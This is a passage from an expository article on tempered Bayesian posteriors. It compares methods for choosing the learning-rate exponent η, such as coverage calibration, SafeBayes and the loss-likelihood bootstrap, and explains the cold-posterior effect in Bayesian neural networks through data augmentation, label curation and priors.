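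The paper's laboratory example allows for an error of about 0.02 in the observed frequency, which corresponds to α = 1,250. Suppose 51% of 100,000 outcomes are successes, and the prior odds that the true probability of success is 1/2 are even. The paper's formulas then give 1/2 a probability of about one in two million under ordinary Bayes and about 0.96 under the coarsened posterior. The coarsened posterior can still reject 1/2 when the observed frequency is well outside the tolerance. If 56% of the outcomes are successes, it gives 1/2 a probability of about 0.004.

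The same idea applies to counting groups in data. Miller and Dunson simulate two groups with lopsided distributions and fit a model that assumes an unknown number of bell-shaped groups. As the sample grows to 10,000, the coarsened posterior stays at two groups, while the ordinary posterior favours more and more because several bell curves fit a lopsided shape better than one does.

This argument gives a direct reason for an exponent below 1, but the analyst has to choose α. In the laboratory example, the only guidance is the 0.02, a judgement about how bad the recording errors might be. If the errors are smaller than expected, the posterior is needlessly vague, which Miller and Dunson name as the method's main disadvantage. With α = 100 and 10,000 perfectly clean observations, the method discards 99% of the information. The derivation is also well founded only when the data can take finitely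 many values. Miller and Dunson call it heuristic for other data, though in the laboratory example the approximation was indistinguishable from the exact answer.

The power form depends on using KL divergence to measure closeness. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) instead uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. In large samples, maximizing the coarsened likelihood under this distance amounts to giving different weights to different observations. A single exponent discounts good and bad observations alike, so when the bad ones can be identified, as in the regression data, separate weights discard less information. In a version of the experiment with polynomial covariates, Grünwald and van Ommen trained standard Bayes at η = 1 on only the points that fit the model's assumptions.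 It performed very well, and so did SafeBayes at η ≈ 0.4 on all the points.

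## The exponent as a calibration between loss and prior

Grünwald and van Ommen, like Miller and Dunson, argue for setting η below 1. Other statisticians treat η as a conversion rate between the loss on the data and the prior, which have no common unit. In their view, a wrong model is no reason to expect η to be below 1 rather than above it. The analyst has to find the value by checking the posterior against something else, usually how much an estimate varies from one sample to the next.

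### Updating in pieces

Many quantities of interest minimize an expected loss. For any population, the mean minimizes expected squared error and the median minimizes expected absolute error. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker asked how to update beliefs about such a minimizer given data but no trusted likelihood. They derived their answer from the requirement that updating on the data in batches give the same result as updating on all of it at once.

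A simplified version of the argument shows how much this requirement fixes. Suppose an update multiplies the prior probability of each θ by a weight g(L), where L is the total loss of θ on the data, and then rescales. Two batches with losses a and b give the weight g(a)g(b) in pieces and g(a + b) all at once. These agree for every pair of losses only if g turns sums into products, and among well-behaved functions only the exponential does that:

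$$g(L) = e^{-\eta L}, \qquad \pi_\eta(\theta \mid x) \propto \pi(\theta)\, e^{-\eta L(\theta)}$$

The weight 1/(1 + L), for example, gives results that depend on how the data are batched. Take two equally probable parameter values, one with loss 0 on each of two batches and the other with loss 1 on each. Updating on one batch at a time gives odds of 4 to 1 for the better value, but updating on both at once gives 3 to 1. Bissiri and colleagues derive the same exponential form from the trade-off between expected loss and distance from the prior, without assuming that an update is a multiplication.

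Every positive η meets the requirement, so the argument gives no reason to prefer η = 0.1 to η = 10. But η must stay the same as data accumulate. The coarsened posterior violates this condition by design. With α = 100, two batches of 50 observations would each get an exponent of 2/3, while all 100 observations together would get 1/2. Re-estimating η after every batch also violates the condition.

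A loss has no natural scale. Doubling it does not change its minimizer, which Wu and Martin give as the rough reason the update needs a free multiplier, η. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies every squared error by 10,000, so η must be divided by 10,000 to keep the posterior unchanged. The value η = 1 is special only when the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a correct model, and the negative log-likelihood of a wrong model has to be scaled like any other loss.

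Giving η a prior and learning it from the same data as θ isn't justified, as Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025) note in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*. One problem is that adding a constant to the loss at every θ changes the joint posterior, which is proportional to π(θ)ρ(η)e^(−ηL(θ)), where ρ is the prior on η. A positive constant favours small values of η and a negative one favours large values, though the constant carries no information and has no effect on the posterior for θ at a given η.

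### A calibration with a known answer

One way to choose η is by the coverage of credible intervals. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. Its coverage is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the target. An analyst would like that share to be 95% as well.

In a normal model with unknown mean θ, an assumed variance of 1 and a flat prior, the tempered posterior after n observations has variance 1/(nη). It is centred at the sample mean, which varies between samples with variance s²/n, where s² is the true variance. The two variances are equal when η = 1/s². The table gives the result for 100 observations.

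| True variance | Standard deviation of the sample mean | Coverage of the 95% interval at η = 1 | η that restores 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 67% | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 95% | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.05 | over 99.9% | 4 |

Tempering can correct for a wrong noise assumption, with an exponent below 1 (a warm update) if the analyst assumed too little noise and above 1 (a cold update) if they assumed too much. In this model the correction is exact, because raising a normal likelihood with variance 1 to the power 1/4 gives, as a function of θ, a normal likelihood with variance 4.

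The example also separates two goals, convergence to the target and correct coverage, that are both called robustness. Wu and Martin cite work by Rianne de Heide and colleagues showing that the posterior converges to the target at the usual fast rate for any η at or below 1/s². An analyst concerned only with convergence can therefore set η too low without much harm. Correct coverage requires η to equal 1/s², so η can be too low or too high. SafeBayes searches only between 0 and 1, so it cannot return the 4 in the last row.

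The same comparison works for any smooth loss in large samples. Let J be the average curvature of the loss at its minimizer, and let K be the variance of the loss's slope there from one observation to the next (with several parameters, both are matrices). Then

$$\text{posterior covariance} \approx \frac{1}{n\eta} J^{-1}, \qquad \text{sampling covariance} \approx \frac{1}{n} J^{-1} K J^{-1}$$

Statisticians call the expression on the right the sandwich covariance. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a correct model, J and K are equal and the match occurs at η = 1. If the model is wrong, J and K generally differ, and Wu and Martin cite a result by Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart showing that coverage can then fall arbitrarily far below the stated level. With a single parameter, setting η = J/K restores the stated coverage. In the normal example, J is 1 and K is the true variance.

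### Several parameters and one number

With several parameters, a single η stretches or shrinks the posterior by the same factor in every direction. Tamano and Tomo (2025), in *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, give the condition under which this is enough for calibration: K must be proportional to J, which need not hold when the model is misspecified.

Suppose an analyst measures two unrelated quantities with means θ₁ and θ₂ and assumes a variance of 1 for both, when the true variances are 4 and 1/4. To have the right width, the interval for θ₁ needs η = 1/4 and the interval for θ₂ needs η = 4, so no single value works for both. In *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching*, Tanaka (2026) concludes that the right η is specific to a particular question about the parameters rather than to the model. For the sum θ₁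 + θ₂, his formula gives 2/4.25, or about 0.47.

### What the rules match

In practice J, K and the true variance are unknown, and statisticians have proposed several methods for estimating a suitable η from the data. These methods match different quantities, so they can disagree even with unlimited data.

*Information matching*, which Holmes and Walker proposed in 2017, compares how far one observation moves the posterior from the prior. The rule measures this movement by the squared difference between the slopes of the log-posterior and the log-prior, averaged over the prior. Tempering multiplies the movement by η². The rule sets η so that the average movement under the real data equals what ordinary Bayes would produce if the best-in-model distribution were the truth:

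$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\text{average movement under the model, at } \eta = 1}{\text{average movement under the real data, at } \eta = 1}}$$

The rule takes little computation because it needs only the model's slopes and the observed data. But equal movement does not guarantee correct coverage. In the normal example with true variance 4 and a prior centred on the true mean with variance v, the formula reduces to the square root of (1 + v)/(4 + v). The rule corrects less as the prior gets vaguer, giving an exponent of 0.63 for v = 1 and 0.99 for v = 100, while correct coverage needs 0.25.

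*The loss-likelihood bootstrap* is the basis of a rule from Simon Lyddon and colleagues in 2019. The bootstrap gives every observation a random weight, finds the θ that minimizes the weighted loss, and repeats this many times. The scatter of the minimizers approximates the sampling covariance. The rule then chooses η so that the posterior carries the same total information as this scatter, where information is the inverse of variance. The result has a closed form:

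$$\eta = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(J K^{-1} J)}{\mathrm{tr}(J)}$$

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The analyst has to estimate J and K but doesn't have to compute the posterior repeatedly. With one parameter the formula reduces to J/K, which is correct. The most precisely estimated parameters dominate the sum when there are several. In the two-variance example the rule gives about 2.1, which further narrows a posterior that is already too narrow for θ₁.

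*Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) places the rule in a family of closed-form choices that differ in how they weight the directions of parameter space. Onizuka proves that one member, tr(J)/tr(K), never exceeds the value from Lyddon and colleagues, so its posterior is at least as spread out. The next table applies these choices to the two-variance example and gives the large-sample coverage of 95% intervals.

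| η | What it matches | Coverage for θ₁ | Coverage for θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | The spread of θ₁ | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.47 | Onizuka's tr(J)/tr(K) | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | Ordinary Bayes | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 2.1 | Lyddon and colleagues' information total | 50% | 99% |
| 4 | The spread of θ₂ | 38% | 95% |

*Coverage calibration*, which Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin published in 2019, skips the matrices and estimates coverage directly.

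1. Compute the best-fitting parameter from the data and let it stand in for the unknown target.
2. Draw new data sets of the same size from the observed data, with replacement.
3. For each new data set, compute the tempered posterior at the current η and check whether its 95% region contains the stand-in.
4. If fewer than 95% of the regions do, lower η. If more do, raise it. Repeat with smaller and smaller steps.

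This works in finite samples and takes the prior into account, but every check requires computing a posterior. Onizuka also objects that the exponent depends on the chosen level, so an analyst who wants both 80% and 95% regions may end up with two different posteriors for one model.

*Posterior predictive checks* test whether the model could plausibly have produced the data. In Zafar and Nicholls's 2024 version, the analyst draws parameters from the tempered posterior, simulates a data set from each draw, and compares the fit of the simulated sets with that of the real data. The share of simulated sets that fit worse than the real data is a p-value, and a small one suggests that the real data fit poorly. The analyst takes the smallest η on a grid at which the p-value is at least 0.10.

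Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proves that this check cannot do the job in the most common model of all, linear regression with normal noise. Suppose first that the analyst fixes the noise variance and uses a flat prior. The posterior mean is then the least-squares fit at every η, so the real data fit equally well at every η. The misfit of a simulated data set around the parameters that generated it does not depend on η either. The p-value is therefore the same for the whole grid:

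$$p(\eta) = P\!\left(\chi^2_n > \frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{\sigma_0^2}\right)$$

RSS is the sum of squared residuals, σ₀² is the assumed variance, and χ²ₙ is a sum of n squared standard normal variables. When the assumed variance is 1 and the true variance is 4, the p-value goes to 0 at every η as the sample grows, so the rule accepts no η, although 1/4 would give correct coverage. When the true variance is instead 1/4, the p-value goes to 1 at every η, so the rule returns the smallest η on the grid, although the right one is 4.

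If the analyst instead treats the noise variance as unknown and gives it the standard uninformative prior, the p-value still changes with η but no longer depends on the data, so the numbers of observations and covariates alone determine the choice of η. In Le's simulations with 80 observations and three coefficients, the rule gave η = 0.1, the lowest value on the grid. The 90% prediction intervals contained 97 to 99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those at η = 1. They were this wide because an exponent of 0.1 gives 80 observations the weight of eight, which is little for estimating four unknowns.

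Le presents this as a boundary result. With strong priors or non-normal likelihoods, the p-value depends on the data again, though not necessarily in a useful way. The proof also does not apply to the model of changing word meanings for which Zafar and Nicholls reported promising results. Still, the result shows the risk of trusting a check on a complicated model before testing the check on a simple one.

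### How the rules compare

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes, information matching, the loss-likelihood rule and coverage calibration on the same simulated problems. In the normal example, across 1,000 data sets per setting, all four did well when the assumed variance was nearly right. As the error in the variance grew, coverage fell for SafeBayes and information matching, while the loss-likelihood rule and coverage calibration stayed at 95%.

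With four regression coefficients, the loss-likelihood rule lost its advantage. In the hardest case, the noise had standard deviation 1 for the 5% of observations with the largest values of the first covariate, 0.1 for the next 90%, and 0.01 for the rest, while the model assumed constant noise variance. The table gives averages over 1,000 data sets, with coverage for a joint 95% region for all four coefficients.

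| Rule | Mean η, n = 100 | Coverage, n = 100 | Mean η, n = 400 | Coverage, n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage calibration | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Information matching | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Loss-likelihood bootstrap | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

All four rules had the same squared error for the estimated coefficients, 0.07 at the smaller sample size and 0.02 at the larger. Changing η altered the reported uncertainty but not the estimates. When Wu and Martin replaced the uneven noise with heavy-tailed noise, three of the rules had about 95% coverage, and the loss-likelihood rule had somewhat less, with 89% in the worst case at 400 observations.

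In another experiment, none of four rules for choosing η corrected for a misspecified model. The minimum clinically important difference is the improvement on a measure such as blood pressure above which patients tend to report that a treatment helped. Wu and Martin estimated this cutoff with a logistic regression, although the true relation had a different shape. In the most severe case, the 95% intervals contained the true cutoff in 73 to 75% of data sets with 100 patients, depending on the rule, but in only 23 to 29% of those with 400. More data made the intervals narrower around the wrong value, and no rule moved η far enough from 1 to compensate.

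Wu and Martin then replaced the logistic model with the loss that defines the cutoff, the number of patients whose report a cutoff predicts wrongly. With this loss, coverage calibration covered the cutoff in 93 to 97% of data sets in every setting, while SafeBayes, which kept η near 1, covered it in 59 to 83%. The change of loss corrected the posterior's location, and choosing η by coverage calibration then corrected its width.

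Coverage calibration clearly performs best, but the comparison favoured it. Wu and Martin judged the rules mainly by coverage, which this rule adjusts η to achieve, and Martin is one of its inventors. They acknowledge that its success is unsurprising and that nobody has proved it achieves the coverage it aims for. SafeBayes is meant to correct slow learning, which hardly appears in these experiments.

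### Predictions barely notice

The choice of η matters much less when the only goal is prediction. McLatchie and colleagues prove that, as data accumulate, the predictions of the tempered posterior become indistinguishable from those of the single best-fitting parameter in the model, uniformly over all η between any two fixed positive numbers. The main condition is that the posterior concentrates around that parameter, and the proof holds even if the model is wrong. In simulations from a normal distribution with η from 0.01 to 100, the distance between the predicted and true distributions barely changed over a wide range of η.

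In the normal example with an assumed variance of 1, the prediction for the next observation has variance 1 + 1/(nη), where the second term is the uncertainty about the mean. At n = 100, this variance is 1.04 for η = 1/4 and 1.0025 for η = 4. If the true variance is 4, a 95% prediction interval contains the next observation about 68% of the time for η = 1/4 and 67% for η = 4. Increasing η sixteenfold therefore makes the interval for the mean a quarter as wide but barely changes the prediction interval, which is far too narrow either way.

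McLatchie and colleagues say that tempering the likelihood alone cannot correct overconfident predictions from a wrong model. They point to a later proposal by Wu and Martin, which raises the model's density to the power η again when making predictions. In the normal example at η = 1/4, this changes the assumed variance of 1 to the true variance of 4 and gives nearly correct prediction intervals.

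Choosing η by predictive accuracy is futile in moderate or large samples because many values predict equally well. In small samples the chosen value is unstable. When McLatchie and colleagues chose η by leave-one-out cross-validation in simulated small samples, most choices were either zero, which gives the data no weight, or infinite, which gives the prior no weight. But η can still affect predictions in small samples. In a coin-tossing example with 100 tosses, some data sets had a clearly best η.

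This result is consistent with the regression experiments of Grünwald and van Ommen, where η greatly affected squared error. With 50 possible covariates and 100 observations, the posterior had not yet concentrated near the best-in-model parameter, so the theorem did not apply. It does not cover the coarsened posterior either, because it allows η to shrink toward zero only if nη grows without limit, and coarsening keeps nη below α. Bayesian neural networks, where researchers first saw predictions improve at exponents above 1, also fail its conditions.

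### Cheaper calibration

The strongest objection to coverage calibration is the amount of computation it requires. In Tanaka's experiments it took a median of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 posterior computations, depending on the problem. His own method usually needs two. The analyst computes the posterior once at a trial η and records the posterior covariance between the quantity of interest and the loss on each observation. Each covariance shows how far the posterior mean would shift if that observation counted slightly more. Subtracting the average shift from each one, squaring the results and adding them up gives an estimate of the sampling variance. The analyst then multiplies η by the ratio of posterior variance to sampling variance and computes the posterior again.

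In the normal example with true variance 4 and 100 observations, a trial run at η = 1 gives a posterior variance of about 0.01 and an estimated sampling variance of about 0.04, so the next η is about 1/4. Tanaka reports coverage near 95% in regression and classification simulations, but somewhat lower coverage in quantile regression. Further rounds sometimes helped in small samples.

*Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (Sugasawa, 2026) has the same aim as the original method but reduces the computation needed for its repeated checks. For each check, Sugasawa gives the observations random weights and reweights one existing set of posterior draws to match, rather than resampling the data and computing a new posterior. New simulation is needed only when η has changed so much that a few draws have most of the weight. Sugasawa reports the same accuracy with a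 small fraction of the computation.

With several parameters, Sugasawa averages the coverage of the separate intervals and warns that this does not guarantee the coverage of each. In the two-variance example, η of about 0.35 gives an average coverage of 95%, but the coverage is 90% for θ₁ and nearly 100% for θ₂.

### Learning η from held-out data

An analyst cannot learn η from the data that update θ, so Lee and colleagues split the sample into a training part, which updates θ, and a held-out part, which scores each value of η. They combine these scores with a prior on η to get a posterior for η, which lets the analyst carry uncertainty about η into the final result.

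For prediction, Lee and colleagues score η by the probability that the trained model gives to each held-out observation separately. For estimation, they use the probability it gives to all the held-out observations jointly. With much held-out data, this joint score favours an η whose posterior puts high density on the best-in-model parameter.

The estimation version fits η to the particular training sample, while coverage calibration chooses it for performance over repeated samples. Suppose the model is correct, with variance 1, the true mean is 1, the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and there are 25 training observations. With unlimited held-out data, the formulas of Lee and colleagues give η ≈ 4 if the training mean is 1.1, η ≈ 1 if it is 1.2 and η ≈ 0.27 if it is 1.4. The posterior is therefore sharper when the training mean happens to fall closer to the true mean. Coverage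 calibration would aim for η of about 1 in all three cases.

A drawback is that the held-out observations no longer inform θ directly. In this example, an analyst with a huge held-out sample would do better to use it to estimate the mean. The method makes more sense when an analyst combines several data sets and trusts one model more than another, as in most of Lee and colleagues' examples.

Lee and colleagues argue that the predictive version can still distinguish between values of η, even though McLatchie and colleagues found that predictions vary little with η. They hold the training sample fixed and let the held-out sample grow, so the differences between values of η stay the same size while the evidence about them accumulates.

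### Making the choice of η irrelevant

When no single η gives the posterior the right covariance matrix, multiplying the draws' deviations by a matrix can. Tamano and Tomo, building on a correction that Benjamin Shaby published in 2014, compute the posterior at any convenient η and then adjust the draws. They subtract the centre of the posterior from each draw, multiply the difference by a matrix that turns the posterior covariance into an estimate of the sandwich covariance, and add back a suitable estimate of the target. In the two-variance example at η = 1, this doubles the deviations for θ₁ and halves those for θ₂. At any other η, the matrix gains a factor of √η, which cancels the exponent's effect on the spread.

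Tamano and Tomo tested the correction on 200 simulated data sets of 500 observations, a tenth of them with large added noise, at twenty values of η from 0.01 to 100. The loss was less sensitive to outliers than squared error and included a penalty that pulled the coefficient toward zero. Without the correction, coverage of the 95% intervals fell from 100% at the smallest η to 10.5% at the largest, and their average width shrank from 2.07 to 0.02. With the correction, coverage stayed between 96.5% and 97.0% and the average width stayed at 0.193.

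Wang, Pati and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models*, avoid the exponent for a class of models of discrete data. For each θ, they choose the weights on the observations that are closest to equal among those that make the weighted slopes of the loss sum to zero. The product of these weights replaces the likelihood. Multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies every slope by the same constant, so the weights do not change and there is no scale to set. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting posterior has the sandwich covariance in large samples.

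After these corrections, it is unclear how much of Bayesian updating is left. Tamano and Tomo acknowledge that their corrected intervals are, to a first approximation, the ordinary non-Bayesian ones around the same estimate, and the main advantage they claim for the posterior draws is convenience. The guarantee also applies only to the minimizer of the chosen loss. In their simulation, the penalty and the outlier-resistant loss put that minimizer at 0.82, and they measured coverage against that value. The coefficient that generated the data was 2, about 24 standard errors above the centre of a typical interval.

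## Cold posteriors: when sharpening the update predicts better

The theorem of McLatchie and colleagues does not cover neural networks. Experiments in 2020 showed that η can strongly affect their predictions, and that the best values can be far above 1.

A neural network turns an input into a prediction using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training looks for one setting of the weights that fits the data. A Bayesian neural network instead starts from a prior over the weights, applies Bayes' rule, and averages the predictions of many networks drawn from the posterior. Many settings fit the training data equally well but disagree about new inputs, so averaging over them should predict better than picking one.

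### The experiment of 2020

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) tested this with a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. The prior on each weight was an independent standard normal.

Nobody can compute the posterior of such a network exactly, so Wenzel and colleagues drew samples from it. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a small batch of images and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. The sampler does essentially the same but adds random noise at every step, with a variance proportional to the temperature T. At T = 0 there is no noise, so the sampler is ordinary training. At any higher temperature the weights never settle, and in the long run they visit each setting in proportion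 to the posterior raised to the power 1/T. The researchers ran the sampler through the data 1,500 times and saved the weights every 50 passes after a warm-up, which gave them 27 networks to average.

At T = 1, the average of these networks classified 88.2% of the test photographs correctly, with a log loss of 0.358. A single network from ordinary training got 92.2% right. The average's accuracy and log loss both improved greatly once T fell below 1/10. At T = 1/10,000 the average still beat both the T = 1 result and the single network. Taken literally, that temperature counts each photograph 10,000 times, as if the data set held 500 million of them.

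A different network, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, also predicted better at temperatures below 1. Its accuracy was about 82.0% at T = 1, and it performed best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

A bad sampler could have caused these results, and Wenzel and colleagues spent much of the paper ruling that out. They checked the random motion of the weights against its known distribution, and 2 of 132 groups of weights fell outside the 99% range, about what chance would produce. On small networks, with data generated from the model and prior, their sampler agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method that corrects its own simulation errors. T = 1 was best there, as theory requires. They also estimated that averaging an unlimited number of networks at T = 1 would have lowered the log loss on the photographs only to 0.341, still worse than the cold averages.

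Wenzel and colleagues found that several earlier papers had already used temperatures far below 1, sometimes by accident. In a 2016 paper, for example, a programming mistake had set T to 1/√n. They knew of no published Bayesian neural network that did well at T = 1.

### Cooling everything or only the likelihood

The sampler cools the whole posterior, so it raises both the prior and the likelihood to the power 1/T, while the tempered posterior of the earlier sections raises only the likelihood to a power. For example, suppose a mean has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and four observations with noise variance 1 have an average of 1.

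| Update | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Whole posterior cooled to T = 1/4 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood alone raised to η = 4 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Cooling the whole posterior keeps the balance between data and prior and only narrows the distribution around the same peak. Raising just the likelihood to a power above one also shifts the balance towards the data.

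Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, points out that cooling a normal prior multiplies its variance by T. With such a prior, cooling the whole posterior to T = 1/4 is therefore the same as using η = 4 on the likelihood and reducing the prior variance from 1 to 1/4. Researchers who fit an approximate posterior by minimizing expected loss plus a KL penalty temper only the likelihood when they shrink the penalty. Wenzel and colleagues list published penalty weights from 1/2 down to 1/100,000.

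### Altered copies of the same photograph

People usually train image networks on altered copies of each photograph, a practice called data augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues randomly flipped images left to right and shifted them by a few pixels. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) attribute the cold-posterior effect largely to data augmentation.

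The sampler uses one random copy of a photograph at a time, so over a long run the photograph's log-likelihood is the average over its copies. Suppose the only alteration is a mirror flip, and the network gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on both versions. The photograph then contributes a factor of 0.9 to the likelihood, where two separate photographs would contribute 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the mirrored copy were as informative as a new photograph, the sampler would be counting half the evidence, and an exponent of 2 would correct this. A mirrored copy is less informative than that, so the right exponent lies somewhere between 1 and the number of copies, but this argument doesn't determine where. Wenzel and colleagues, working from their own theory of augmentation, concluded that the count should not be changed.

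To see what the posterior does without augmentation, Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on all the training data at once, using 512 of Google's specialized AI chips. The run on CIFAR-10 took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training, far too much for a working system. They also replaced the network component that makes the likelihood of one image depend on the others in its batch. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly when trained without augmentation. The corrupted images are the test photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage.

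| Method | Ordinary test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average at T = 1 | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Single network, ordinary training | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Average of 50 separately trained networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |

The uncooled posterior performed best on ordinary test images. When Izmailov and colleagues then reran the 2020 paper's code without augmentation, the advantage of cooling disappeared. An appendix to the 2020 paper had already contained a hint of this. Wenzel and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 without augmentation and found 87.8% accuracy at T = 0.0193 and 87.1% at T = 1, with practically equal log loss. They called the result slightly inconclusive.

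This is strong evidence for the photographs, but it doesn't settle the question. Wenzel and colleagues used no augmentation on the film reviews and still found that cooling helped, while Izmailov and colleagues found T = 1 best for accuracy and log loss with the same kind of network. The two studies used different samplers and different prior variances (1 in one and 1/40 in the other), so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered. Cooling also made predictions more robust on corrupted images. The 89.6% is the best result among methods that used no augmentation, and the single network in the 2020 paper reached 92.2% with augmentation. A practitioner who wants the highest accuracy will use augmentation and still has to choose an exponent.

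### Labels that five people agreed on

Aitchison explains cold posteriors by how the data sets were built. The makers of CIFAR-10 told their student labellers to leave out an image when in doubt, and one of the makers then checked every label. The makers of ImageNet kept an image only when several paid labellers agreed. A typical Bayesian neural network, however, treats each label as one person's answer.

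Suppose five people label every image independently, and an image enters the data set only if all five give the same label. If the network with weights θ gives "cat" a probability p for one labeller, the probability that all five say "cat" is

$$p \times p \times p \times p \times p = p^5$$

The likelihood of the kept label is therefore the ordinary likelihood to the fifth power. For kept images, the correct model gives η = 5, and using η = 1 discards four of the five answers. Suppose one setting of the weights gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.80. At η = 1, one kept image labelled "cat" favours the more confident setting by a factor of 1.19, and ten such images favour it by a factor of 5.6. At η = 5, the factors are 2.4 and about 5,400.

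The fifth power combines two pieces of evidence, that the five labellers agreed and which label they chose. If a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the probability that all five labellers agree is 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ = 0.088. For a network that gives 0.95 and 0.05, it is 0.774. The image's presence in the data set therefore favours the second network by almost nine to one, even before its label is considered.

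Aitchison's model answers an objection that Wenzel and colleagues raised in their 2020 paper. They noticed that probabilities raised to a power above 1 no longer add up to one. The fifth powers of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, add up to 0.088, which leaves 0.912 unassigned. One can assign the remainder to an extra outcome, but they dismissed this as un-Bayesian because, they argued, the extra outcome can never happen. In Aitchison's model it happens often, whenever the labellers disagree and someone throws the image away.

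The discarded images are also the weak point of the argument. They are evidence that a good network should be unsure in some places, and a full model would include them, but nobody has them and cooling leaves them out. In tests on artificial data, Aitchison found that η = 1 was best when the model included the discarded images. When he trained on kept images alone and scored the predictions on kept and discarded images together, the best η was still around 1. The best η rose with the number of labellers, roughly matching it, only when he also dropped the ambiguous images from the test set. Curation therefore explains why cooling improves scores on a curated test set, but the same cooling might not improve predictions on uncurated photographs.

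Aitchison also tested the idea on real data from Galaxy Zoo, a collection of galaxy images with about 50 volunteer classifications each. He drew one set of 12,500 images at random and another from the images on which the volunteers agreed most. Cooling cut the test error by a factor of about three on the high-agreement images but by only about 20% on the random ones. In another experiment, on a version of CIFAR-10 with around 50 labels per image, cooling helped a lot when he trained on the usual single label and hardly at all when he trained on all 50.

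That last result is weaker evidence for curation than it seems. Fifty unanimous labels raise the likelihood of an image to the fiftieth power, which is already a strong form of cooling, so any explanation in which the network needs a sharper likelihood also predicts that further cooling will add little. The Galaxy Zoo comparison is better evidence because it changes only the selection of images. The result of Izmailov and colleagues counts against curation as the whole explanation, since CIFAR-10 is just as curated without augmentation as with it.

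### More label noise in the model than in the data

A related account drops the labellers and looks at the noise the model expects. If two people label the same clear photograph of a horse, they will almost certainly agree. A Bayesian neural network with a standard prior may put a noticeable probability on their disagreeing. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, worked this out for a simplified two-class model, where the prior gave a 2% chance that a second label would differ from the first. Cooling to T = 0.01 reduced that to about 0.4%. ("Aleatoric" uncertainty is the part that more data cannot remove.)

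They then set up a regression with controlled noise, drawing a smooth curve from a known prior and generating 100 points around it with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They kept that prior fixed and fitted the curve under three assumptions about the noise.

| Assumed noise (true value 0.1) | Temperature with the lowest log loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 (cold) |
| 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | Above 1 (warm) |

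This repeats the normal-mean example from the previous section, in which the right η was above 1 when the analyst had assumed too much noise. In this model, cooling multiplies both the noise variance and the prior variance of the curve by T. At T = 0.01, the assumed noise standard deviation falls from 1 to the correct 0.1, but the prior variance, which had been correct, falls to a hundredth of the right value. The best temperature is a compromise between correcting the noise and preserving the prior.

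Adlam and colleagues had no such clean result for classification, because no single number sets the label noise of a ten-class model. They offer their account as part of the explanation. Aitchison's results fit it. When he added wrong labels to the curated images, cooling helped less, and with enough wrong labels, temperatures close to 1 did better.

### Poor priors and confident ones

Wenzel and colleagues leaned towards blaming the prior. They drew networks from it, before any training, and found that a typical one assigned nearly all the photographs to the same few classes, which is an unreasonable thing to expect of an image classifier. But the effect remained at every prior variance they tried. Larger networks, for which a prior on individual weights is harder to reason about, needed more cooling.

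Other groups have tried to improve the prior, with modest success. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) reports that Fortuin and colleagues got better results from priors with heavier tails. Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of prior made little difference. On the film reviews, a heavier-tailed prior scored 86.9% and a normal one 86.6%.

Changing the prior can always reproduce the effect of cooling. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* writes out the construction, which raises the class probabilities to the power η, rescales them to sum to one, and moves the rescaling factor into the prior. At η = 5, the factor is 0.088 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.774 for 0.95 and 0.05. This factor is the chance that five labellers agree, and as part of the prior it favours networks that are confident on the training images.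 The posterior is the same whether the factor is treated as evidence from curation or as a prior belief in clean labels.

Marek and colleagues tried to write down such a prior openly and keep η = 1. They started with a Dirichlet prior on the predicted class probabilities ŷ₁, …, ŷ_K, an idea they credit to Kapoor and colleagues:

$$\log p(\hat y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\alpha - 1)\log \hat y_k + \text{constant}$$

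For α below 1, this gives higher density to confident predictions. With two classes and α = 0.5, a prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 1.67 times the density of an even split. The density is the same whichever class the network favors, so only the labels determine which class it should favor.

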